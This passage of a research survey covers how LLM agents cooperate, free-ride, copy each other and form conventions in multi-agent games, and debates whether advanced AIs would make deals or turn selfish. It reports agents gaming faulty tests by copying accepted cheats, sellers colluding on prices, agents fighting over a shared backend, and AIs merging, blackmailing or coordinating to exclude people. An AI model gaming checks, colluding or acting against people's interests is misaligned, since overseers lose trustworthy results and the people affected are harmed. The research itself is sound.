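#### When partners pay too much

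Grok's effect on its partners was almost the opposite of Qwen's. In groups with five Grok agents, Haiku contributed 16.1 units, Gemini 14.6 and Luna 10.5, compared with 19 to 21 in groups with other models. Despite these lower contributions, the groups with Grok still reached the target in every game with Haiku or Gemini and in nearly every game with Luna.

About nine-tenths of the reduction in payments by Haiku and Gemini came after the pool had reached 120, when further payments were pointless, so most of it was not a deliberate attempt to leave the paying to Grok. About two-thirds of Luna's reduction came earlier, so Luna was relying on Grok to pay. When the two shared a table, a Luna agent earned 14.5 units more than a Grok agent on average. A success rate for the whole group would not show this difference.

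### Which model spreads

Huynh and colleagues also calculated which model would spread if agents tended to copy others that earned more. They used payoffs from the actual games and assumed that new models arrive so rarely that each one either takes over or disappears before the next arrives. This assumption rules out a lasting mixture of models, so the results show only which model would make up the whole population most of the time.

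In a population of six that all played in one group, selection favored Qwen, which tended to pay slightly less than its partners. Qwen dominated the population 89% of the time at a risk of 10%, 66% at 50% and 47% at 90%. At 90% risk, the groups produced by selection would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model were picked at random. In a population of 30 that played in random groups of six, Gemini dominated almost all the time at risks of 50% and 90%. Selection still favored Qwen at 10%, where missing the target carries little risk.

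The payoffs at 90% risk help explain the difference. When one Qwen agent joins five Gemini agents, it earns about 9.5 units and they earn about 9.2 each. In a population of six, there are no other agents to compare, so Qwen looks slightly better, even though each Gemini agent would have earned 20 without it. In a population of 30 with one Qwen agent, each Gemini agent is grouped with it only 5 times in 29. Gemini agents then average about 18.1 units, nearly twice what Qwen earns, so the Qwen agent's owner has good reason to switch to Gemini.

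Gemini can displace Qwen indirectly, through Haiku. In a population of 30 Qwen agents at 90% risk, a single Gemini newcomer has only a 7% chance of taking over. A Haiku newcomer has an 87% chance, because its extra payments sometimes rescue the group, and a Gemini newcomer then has a 90% chance of replacing Haiku by paying slightly less. Gemini still wins in the long run if Haiku is unavailable, but the example shows that one model can help another take over even if it is later replaced itself.

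The result changes even in small populations. Gemini overtakes Qwen at seven agents when the risk is 90% and at eight when it is 50%. Which model wins is less certain. Without Qwen, Luna would win in the population of six, and without Gemini, Luna would win in the population of 30 at moderate and high risk. Luna also narrowly leads the population of six at those risks if payoffs only weakly influence copying.

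Willis and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in their simulation of hundreds of agents. Selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups and lowered everyone's payoffs in all three of their games, including one with a collective risk. But they enlarged the groups, whereas Huynh and colleagues kept six players in each group and enlarged only the surrounding population. One agent's contribution is less likely to decide the outcome in a bigger group, so agents have more reason to hold back. Selection might therefore favor cooperative agents in a large market made up of small teams and selfish ones in a single project with hundreds of members. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation for the conflicting results.

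### An orchard and a river

In the common-pool game, agents had only ten moves to learn about their partners. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models much longer. Five agents move around a grid and score points only for the apples they eat themselves. They play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, cannot talk to each other, and carry notes from one trial to the next. The study compared groups of five copies of the same model with mixed groups, in which Claude Opus 5.5 played alongside one agent each of Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. It used only three maps for each game, so small differences mean little.

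#### The orchard

In one game, a picked apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby, and faster when there are more of them. Agents that strip a patch bare get nothing more from it. No group kept its orchard alive for a whole trial, but groups of Opus 5.5 preserved theirs much longer than the others did. They averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the other six models tested. Opus 5.5 scored higher partly because of its restraint in picking and partly because it picked 72% of its apples at the ripeness worth the most points, compared with 35% to 52% for the other models.

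In the mixed group, this advantage disappeared. The orchard died as quickly as it did with groups of the other models, and Opus 5.5 scored about the same as its partners. It still picked apples at the best stage but stopped leaving any to grow back. It wrote in one note that "Apples held back mostly go to others". In another, it wrote that it had fired a beam that sends a rival back to its starting point, but the rival still stripped the trees.

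Agents also lost some of this restraint when grouped with copies of themselves. Groups of Opus 5.5 kept their orchards alive longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all the agents concluded that saving apples was not worthwhile because the others would eat them. Mixing models seems to have made this breakdown of trust happen sooner.

#### The river

In the other game, apples grow only if somebody keeps cleaning a polluted river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. Here Opus 5.5 kept cooperating in the mixed group. It did a growing share of the cleaning over the five trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. It wrote in its notes that one agent never cleaned and that it would carry on anyway.

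The mixed group collected more apples than any group of copies except the Opus 5.5 group. But Opus 5.5 scored far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. Mixing models at the river mainly changed who benefited from Opus 5.5's behavior, whereas in the orchard it had changed the behavior itself.

A further test suggests why one cooperator was enough at the river but not in the orchard. The researchers used GPT-6 Luna for all five agents and told some to care about the whole group and others to care only about themselves. In the orchard, selfish agents scored more than cooperative ones no matter how many of the others cooperated. At the river, a lone cooperator scored more than agents in an entirely selfish group, because there were few apples without a cleaner.

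Cleaning can therefore be worthwhile even for a selfish agent that expects nobody else to do it, much as yielding is the best response to a hawk. Opus 5.5 may have been generous, or it may have judged that it would eat even less if the river became dirty. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show what Opus 5.5 would have earned if it had stopped cleaning.

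The orchard might have lasted longer if the agents had been able to make agreements or reward restraint. *CoopEval* (2026) tested such mechanisms with every match-up of its models. Without the mechanisms, all the models always defected. In theory, each mechanism should sustain cooperation, but their effects varied greatly in mixed populations. According to Huynh and colleagues, who cite this work, cooperation that depended on repeated play weakened when the players differed.

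### Choosing whom to deal with

Agents that can choose their partners could protect themselves by dropping those that defect. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin et al., 2026) tested this with four small, now outdated models. Eight agents started with $1.00 each and played 16 rounds. In each round, an agent could either pay 5 cents per neighbor to give each neighbor 10 cents, or pay nothing. Agents then had chances to drop a neighbor or add a new one. In single-model runs all eight agents used the same model, and in mixed runs each of the four models controlled two agents.

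The initial network was either clustered, built around a few well-connected hubs, or random. The table gives the cooperation rate in single-model runs, then in mixed runs.

| Model | Clustered network | Hub network | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100%, 94% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100%, 97% | 100%, 97% | 86%, 87% |
| Gemma 3 | 19%, 44% | 47%, 53% | 76%, 81% |
| Phi-3 | 32%, 28% | 40%, 31% | 43%, 37% |
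| Average of the four | 63%, 66% | 72%, 70% | 76%, 76% |

Mixing the models barely changed the average cooperation rate, because Gemma cooperated more in mixed groups and Phi-3 cooperated less, by roughly the same amount. Most of the changes are only a few percentage points, and Fardnia and colleagues give no margins of error, but Gemma's rise from 19% to 44% in the clustered network is probably more than chance. It had far more cooperative neighbors there than among copies of itself.

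Agents could drop partners, but this did little to punish defectors. In the mixed runs that began with a clustered network, the average agent soon had 6.5 of its seven possible neighbors and kept about that many. Mistral and Llama therefore went on giving to neighbors that often gave nothing back.

### Performance with unfamiliar partners

Two agents that run on the same model can also differ if their developers give them different instructions and software. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that isolated this kind of difference. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The agents had to haggle over fruit, decide whether to join a strike, agree on a pub with friends, form an alliance between villages and play a series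 of games on a reality show.

The organizers scored each agent in situations and with partners that its developers had not seen. Sometimes copies of the agent made up most of the group, alongside a few strangers, and sometimes the agent was the only visitor in an established group. A good cooperator should do well in both positions, since the majority has to withstand uncooperative newcomers and a visitor has to work out the local customs.

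Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score (0) to the best (1). Only five did clearly better than a simple baseline agent. Situations that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better in the practice situations, so the teams may have tuned their agents too closely to familiar partners.

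The five highest-ranked agents and the baseline then played one another. The agent that had ranked first finished last by Elo rating, behind even the baseline, and the agent that had ranked fourth won. In the original ranking, the leader was only 24 points ahead of the eventual winner, which implied that it would do better in about 53% of comparisons. Among the finalists, it trailed the winner by 128 points, which implies about 32%. Other ways of combining the same results put the former leader fourth of six, so it probably fell less far than the Elo ratings suggest, but every method ranked the same agent first.

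## What makes agents behave alike

The variety in a mixed group may not last. Most people could end up using the same model, agents could copy what they see others do, and a group could settle on a convention that every member follows. Any of these would make the population more uniform, even if no type of agent earned more than another. But agents that behave alike can still collude, crowd a resource or fight.

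### Copies of one model

In an early version of Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work at the same time. Eighteen of them named their branch (a separate line of changes to the code) "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen almost any name. In a writing workshop where agents could write about anything, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked the agents in another group to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

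Two agents on the same model differ only in the text they have received and the software that runs them. If those match, their choices mostly match too. This matters most when the agents share a resource that only some of them can use at once. Suppose ten agents each choose between two servers, and a server fails if more than seven agents use it. If each agent flips its own coin, a server fails 11% of the time. If all ten always make the same choice as one another, a server fails every time. In both cases each agent picks each server half the time, so testing the agents one by one would not reveal the problem.

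Anthropic saw a similar failure when it asked agents to manage job queues for a shared system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Agents built on different models might have done the same, since asking more often probably helps each agent whatever the others do. But a more varied group would have been more likely to include an agent that tried something else. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, though it expects the results to depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate.

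In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly lowered their rewards. With the payoffs used earlier, two agents that always make the same choice get either 3 each for cooperating or 1 each for defecting. Neither can exploit the other, but both can still end up with 1.

Anthropic also connects similarity to collusion in its pricing game, where sellers matched prices to the penny without a private channel. The connection is plausible because a seller that would match a rival's price can expect a copy of itself to do the same. But matching was also profitable for each seller, and Anthropic does not describe a version of the game played by different models. Different models can also collude, as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did in the vending contest, though both are Claude models.

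Likeness does not guarantee peace, since the agents that fought over the shared backend were also copies of one model.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claudes. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. How much they vary will depend partly on how many different models there are.

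### Whether advanced AIs will be mostly alike

AI safety researchers have debated since 2020 whether AI agents will behave alike. The argument that they will is mainly economic. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so a developer that can afford to train one can also afford to run many copies. Most other organizations will find it cheaper to license that model than to train their own. Those that train their own, such as governments that don't want to depend on another country's system, will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. If developers then use their models to help build the next ones, similarities may carry over from one generation to the next.

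Military aircraft offer a precedent for convergence. Almost all the fighters of the First World War were biplanes with cloth-covered frames, and by the Second World War the main powers had all moved to metal monoplanes. Perhaps very different designs are seldom evenly matched, so everyone soon abandons the worse one. But how much convergence one sees depends on how broadly one defines the technology, since balloons, helicopters and jets have coexisted for decades. One exception is the Manhattan Project, which developed two kinds of atomic bomb at once because nobody was sure which would work better, and both worked.

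A more serious objection is that AI systems with the same design could still treat other agents differently. Developers train models further for different purposes and on different data, and this later training may shape their dispositions more than the design does. People who expect similar behavior reply that once a model is general enough, adapting it to a task changes only which task it does and not its underlying goals.

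Evidence from current models mostly supports the objection. The models in Affonso's games differed far more in how often they cooperated than in how well they coordinated. Anthropic also seems to have changed how Claude treated its rivals, for better and worse, by leaving out part of its later training. The economic argument still explains well why so many agents run on each popular model. Together, these points suggest a population of a few large groups of copies, with little variety within each group and a good deal between groups. In such a population, one developer's training decision could change the behavior of millions of agents at once.

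Participants also debated what would follow if advanced AIs were alike. Some expected them to coordinate easily, which would make failed bargains unlikely. Others pointed out that people are also built very similarly but often fail to agree, and that even identical systems can conflict if each one's goals refer to itself, as when each puts its own user first.

### Copying a teammate

Agents can also become more alike after people start using them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code that treated the test inputs as special cases and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could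 fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

The first 14 experiments used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked each entry accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if not. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

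A later experiment varied how many accepted cheats an agent saw. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% shows that agents can behave alike without copying each other. In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents (44%) cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they didn't, so many agents were responding in the same way to the same sentence. The further rise from 44% to 96% is much better evidence of imitation, because only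 the record changed.

#### Permission or method

An accepted cheat might spread because agents take acceptance as permission, or because they learn from the code how to pass a test that correct solutions fail. Vaid favors the first explanation. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. That is still far above the rate for agents working alone, so learning that a method exists probably matters a lot too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated. Removing rejected cheats from the record might work better than labeling them, but Vaid did not test this.

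The agents could also influence each other toward honesty. When their record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Social influence therefore made the teams more uniform, but what the agents saw determined whether most of them were honest.

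The habit of cheating seems to depend on what remains in an agent's context. Agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the previous agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32% if it had not. Restarting agents might therefore remove much of this similarity, but not a tendency that came from training.

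#### Spread through a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. Nothing in these networks had a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the round after they could first see its code, and 30% did so three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A cheat can therefore spread from neighbor to neighbor, but perhaps only on some problems.

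#### Copying across models

Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But in another study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A model that does not copy could protect a mixed network. Suppose each cheater leads an average of two of its six neighbors to cheat, so the number of new cheaters doubles each round at first. If a model that never copies runs half of the agents, each cheater leads only one other agent to cheat on average, and the number of new cheaters stops growing. With a larger share of resistant agents, the cheating stops spreading. Vaid did not test this, because all the agents in the networks used Luna.

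Agents may also be less willing to follow unfamiliar models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven scripted peers. The models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label. The rate was 16.4% when the peers were labeled as members of the same model family, though this rise could be due to chance. It fell to 6.9% when they were labeled as GPT models. Assigning the peers to a different color group reduced the rate even more, to 4.2%, so the drop with the GPT label probably doesn't reflect a specific distrust of GPT.

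Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate at which they followed a wrong majority of unlabeled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of group labels. Differences between model families may therefore do little to stop agents that reason at length from copying each other.

### Agreeing on arbitrary choices

A convention is a choice that works because others make it too, such as which side of the road to drive on. Groups can develop one even when nobody sets an example. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with the naming game. In each interaction, two random agents from a group of 24 each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five interactions but did not know it belonged to a larger group.

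With all four models tested, the whole group settled on one convention, and with three of them it did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. When agents had only two letters to choose from, those that had just matched kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. A letter that became slightly more common therefore produced more matches and gained more users, even if no agent was aiming for general agreement.

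Separate groups of agents running the same model also tended to choose the same convention. Given the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents at first chose each about half of the time, but their groups settled on M more often. The preference appeared only after agents remembered some past interactions, so testing one agent's first choice would not have predicted it.

A few agents that never change their choice can sometimes overturn a convention. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted.

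#### How strongly agents follow the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested groups of up to 1,000 agents. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw a list of the others' choices and chose again, with no reward for agreeing and no memory of earlier rounds. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option followed the equation

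P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the first option's share minus the other option's share, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly a model follows the majority, and β = 1 is the dividing line between a majority that tends to grow and one that tends to shrink. Suppose 60% of agents hold the first option, so that m is 0.2. The next agent chooses that option 69% of the time if β is 2, which tends to enlarge the majority, but only 55% of the time if β is 0.5, which tends to reduce it.

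Larger groups need a stronger pull to reach full agreement, with a β of about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But for most models, β falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely above a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. More capable models generally had higher limits, so this pull could make agents behave more alike as models improve.

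*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the limit arises because models have difficulty reading long lists. They recognize a large majority in a group of any size, but have trouble detecting a small one when the list is long. If this explanation is right, giving agents a running total might let much larger groups agree. However, De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in simple counting tasks between models or list lengths, which is some evidence against it.

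These agents did no real work together. In Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo says the results show a basic ingredient of coordination but do not show that agents can cooperate on complex tasks. Such tasks would also require agents to resist a majority that is wrong.

#### Agreement on something the agents do not favor

Following the majority can keep a group in a position its members would not otherwise choose. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as preferring cats or dogs and supporting more or less immigration. To represent a model's own preference, they added a number h to the equation, changing βm to β(m + h).

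Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks its preferred option 60% of the time. But if 90% of the group holds the other option, an agent picks its preferred one only 6% of the time. Because 6% is less than the 10% of agents that already hold the preferred option, the group moves further away from it and settles with more than 95% holding the other option.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs allowed this kind of trap for Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for the GPT model. In one test, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group changed its position and did not change back after the researchers removed those agents. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect, because the model's own preference was too strong. The agents in these tests answered without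 reasoning at length and saw only others' opinions, not their arguments. Agents that reason may be harder to trap, since reasoning reduced conformity so much in Soffer and colleagues' experiments.

### Conventions among different models

The groups in the experiments on letters and opinions each used only one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng et al., 2026) mixed models to see whose convention would win. Each group had 24 agents, with eight agents each from a large, a medium and a small model in the same family. Each model's agents started with a memory full of their own meaningless label, so the group began in complete disagreement. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory.

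In all seven model families, groups most often adopted the strongest model's label. With two models and two labels, the stronger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time, depending on the family. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to stronger models being more consistent. A stronger model tends to repeat the most common label in its memory more often than that label's share of the memory would suggest, so other agents' labels have less effect on what it says.

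They describe the process with the same replicator equation that represents selection. A label's "payoff" is its share of what the agents say multiplied by a strength that depends on which model introduced it. For the Gemma 4 family, the estimated strength was 3.44 for the largest model and 2.52 for the smallest. If only their two labels remained and the large model's had a share x, it would tend to spread when

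3.44x > 2.52(1 − x),

or when x is above 42%. As in the stag hunt, the starting mix matters, so a weaker model can set the convention if enough agents use it.

Differences between developers mattered less than differences in strength. In games that mixed similar-sized models from Gemma 4 and two generations of Qwen, the models won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is fairly close to an even split. A convention can therefore spread across model families, at least in this game.

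Some mixed groups, however, never fully agree. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) combined Qwen models with Yi and TinyLlama, and the group failed to reach full agreement under every tested rule that let agents keep their memories. Yi agents could coordinate with each other, since groups of only Yi agents ended in agreement in all 18 settings of one such rule. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that mixed groups took longer to agree than groups of one model, and that a central agent sided more often with agents that shared its model.

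Working groups can also form outside such games. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 separately run OpenAI agents had formed a working collective.

The agents in the naming games had no reason to care which label they settled on, but agents with different users often would. Suppose two agents can store their shared data in either of two formats, and their users prefer different ones. Each agent gets 4 if both use its own user's preferred format, 2 if both use the other, and nothing if they choose differently. Both gain by agreeing, but each has a reason to hold out for its own user's format. Two copies of a stubborn model might hold out indefinitely, while a stubborn agent and a more flexible one would quickly agree on the stubborn agent's format.

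## Arguments that advanced AI agents would all cooperate or all fight

Several writers expect agents much more capable than today's to end up with the same tendency, whatever habits they start with. Some predict that such agents will make deals with each other, and others that competition will make them selfish. Still others expect AIs to unite against people, or to trade with people and otherwise leave them alone. Each prediction assumes something about what the agents can do or want, and changes when agents differ in that respect.

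### Capable agents will make deals

1. A fight destroys resources, so some deal exists that both sides would prefer.
2. Capable agents will recognize this.
3. Capable agents can overcome whatever stands in the way of a deal.
4. Therefore, capable agents will make deals instead of fighting.

The first premise has exceptions, such as spiteful agents and agents that lose nothing by fighting. Clifton adds that a conflict can be very harmful to people even if the AIs involved do not find it harmful. The second premise seems fairly safe, and most of the dispute is about the third.

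One reason to believe the third premise is that AIs might be able to merge. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, Dai (2008) compares two AIs with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the people who run the larger company may serve their own interests instead of its owners'. Dai suggests that merging could be much more attractive to AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue the goals of both. They might build it somewhere both can monitor, transfer their resources to it gradually to limit what either could gain by cheating, and then shut themselves down.

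Critics reply that today's models have no explicit list of goals to combine, and that reading a network's weights to learn its goals is about as practical as two people exchanging brain scans to build trust. But two AIs might be able to merge without decoding their goals. The new AI could run both networks, have each score every possible plan, and choose the plan with the highest combined score.

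The AIs would still have to bargain if the merged AI added up their scores. Suppose it has 100 units of resources. A's network gives a plan 1 point for each unit spent on A's goal, and B's network gives it 2 points for each unit spent on B's. The plan with the highest total spends all 100 units on B's goal, but if the AIs agreed to triple A's scores, the highest-scoring plan would spend all 100 on A's. They would therefore have to bargain over how to weight the scores, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its own. They could instead fix each side's share of the resources in advance, but then they would have to bargain over the shares, as they would without a merger.

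Merging would help more with enforcement. In the earlier case, the stronger agent wins 80% of fights, and the agents could avoid the losses from fighting by holding a lottery with the same odds. But if the stronger agent can fight anyway after losing the lottery, the weaker one keeps the prize only when it wins both the lottery and the fight, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A jointly built AI that controlled the prize could enforce the lottery's result and restore the weaker agent's 20% chance.

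Software may be harder to hold to a deal than a person is, because a program that breaks an agreement might copy itself elsewhere, while a person has a body and cannot easily hide from a court. AIs may also be harder to predict than people if their goals and ways of thinking vary more. Those who expect advanced AIs to cooperate answer that developers can try far more designs than evolution did, and will look for ones that coordinate well because this gives them a competitive advantage. That is plausible for agents that cooperate only with those that cooperate in return. But an agent that gets the benefits of cooperation without contributing has an even larger advantage, so a search for successful designs could also find free riders.

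#### Cooperating without a deal

Some writers think that very capable agents would not even need to communicate. Good reasoners reach the same answers to the same questions, so an agent that decides to cooperate could conclude that the others have decided the same. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, let q be the chance that the other agent's choice matches one's own. Cooperating then brings 3q on average, and defecting brings q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better when

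3q > 5 − 4q,

so q must be above five-sevenths, or about 71%.

The reasoning is controversial because neither agent's choice causes the other's. It also requires the other agent's choice to match whether the first agent cooperates or defects. If the other agent cooperates 90% of the time regardless, an agent that cooperates will usually see a match, but it would still do better by defecting. Exact copies in the same situation come closest to meeting this requirement. Two excellent reasoners with different goals or information can correctly reach different conclusions, and a weak reasoner may not follow the argument.

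#### Changing goals in order to bargain

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI could also have reason to change its own goals so that it can cooperate, bargain and make promises more effectively. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If intelligent agents adjust their goals to suit their dealings with others, intelligence and goals are not fully independent.

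This is weaker support for the argument for deals than it seems, because Miller and colleagues also include threats and blackmail among the reasons. In the 80% case, the weaker agent expects 10 from a fight, so it would normally accept an offer of 11. If it visibly changed itself to hate any offer below 25, the stronger agent would do better to give up 25 and keep 75 than to fight for an expected 70. But the two would fight if the stronger agent had meanwhile changed itself to reject anything below 85.

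The argument that all agents would cooperate depends mainly on the assumption that they can all check each other and make binding commitments with little effort. Avoiding a fight in the 80% case saves 20 units, so a deal is worthwhile only if checking it takes less than that. Suppose two strong agents can check each other using 2 units, but a weak agent would need 25 to check a strong one. The strong agents will then make deals with each other, but strong and weak agents will not make deals that require checking. Better coordination among strong agents could therefore leave weaker agents, and people, outside the deals.

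### Competition will make agents selfish

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued from evolution that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, analyze the argument and reject it as it stands. Its main steps are:

1. AIs differ from one another, differ in how often they are copied, and pass on their traits when this happens. These are the conditions for natural selection.
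2. Competition between companies and between countries will make selection stronger than developers' efforts to control it.
3. Natural selection favors selfishness except under special conditions.
4. Those conditions will not hold for advanced AIs.
5. Therefore, the AIs that spread will be selfish.

"Selfish" here describes behavior that helps a type of AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet the minimal conditions in the first premise, but doubt that selfishness follows.

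#### Conditions for cooperation

Evolution can produce cooperation when individuals help their relatives, when they meet again and can return favors, when a good reputation brings help from others, and when cooperative groups outcompete selfish ones. Hendrycks's argument that these conditions will fail is mainly about cooperation between AIs and people. AIs are not our relatives, and once they are far more capable than we are, they may gain little from our favors or our good opinion.

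The same conditions could hold rather well between AIs. Biologists often express the effect of kinship as the rule that helping spreads when r × b is greater than c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r measures how much more often than chance a helper's partner is of the same type. If b is 3 and c is 1, helping spreads when r is above one-third. If a company runs all its agents on one model and has them deal mostly with each other, r could easily exceed that. When agents meet at random in a mixed market, r is zero and helping does not spread this way.

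Selection could therefore produce AIs that cooperate closely with their copies and treat everyone else badly, much as chimpanzees cooperate within their troop and are hostile to neighboring ones. Even if the fourth premise is right about AIs and people, it may not show that AIs will generally fight each other.

#### More options, fewer partners

A common defense of the third premise is that an agent with fewer scruples has more options. An agent told never to break the law cannot take some profitable actions that are open to an agent told only to avoid getting caught. All else equal, the second agent should earn at least as much.

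All else is often not equal, because other agents respond to what an agent is able to do. In the earlier example of shifting power, the rising agent got only 30 because its rival could not trust its promise and attacked. It would have got 45 if it had been unable to break that promise. Having fewer options, for example because of scruples, can therefore help an agent, but only if others can verify the restriction. Otherwise the agent gives up those options without gaining any trust.

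#### What a market rewards

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what competition does to language-model agents. Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different system prompts. Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer to an arithmetic problem. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, accuracy did not matter but each token of output cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent took its place, using a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt. The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had done.

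| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

To make a profit, an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time in the first market and use fewer than 100 tokens in the second. Although the second market did not reward wrong answers, accuracy collapsed there because short answers left less room for working out the problem. Accuracy also tended to rise under random replacement, so the way the prompts were rewritten may explain part of the rise to 94%, but it cannot explain the fall to 10%.

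These results support the worry that competition can produce harmful traits that nobody chose, but they do not show that the traits will be selfish, because the same model changed in opposite directions under two payment rules. The agents also had no chance to help or harm each other directly.

Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another. The more successful half survived each generation and advised the new agents. Over ten generations under the same survival rule, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those based on Gemini 1.5. The changes might have come from how new agents wrote their strategies rather than from selection, but in either case competition did not make every model more selfish.

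Whether agents fight also depends on the type of competition. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of agents' actions when the agents had to compete to survive, even at moderate pressure. When all the agents survived but competed for mates, there were no attacks. These results show how existing models react to a description of their situation, not what many generations of selection would produce.

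#### Breeding and running wild

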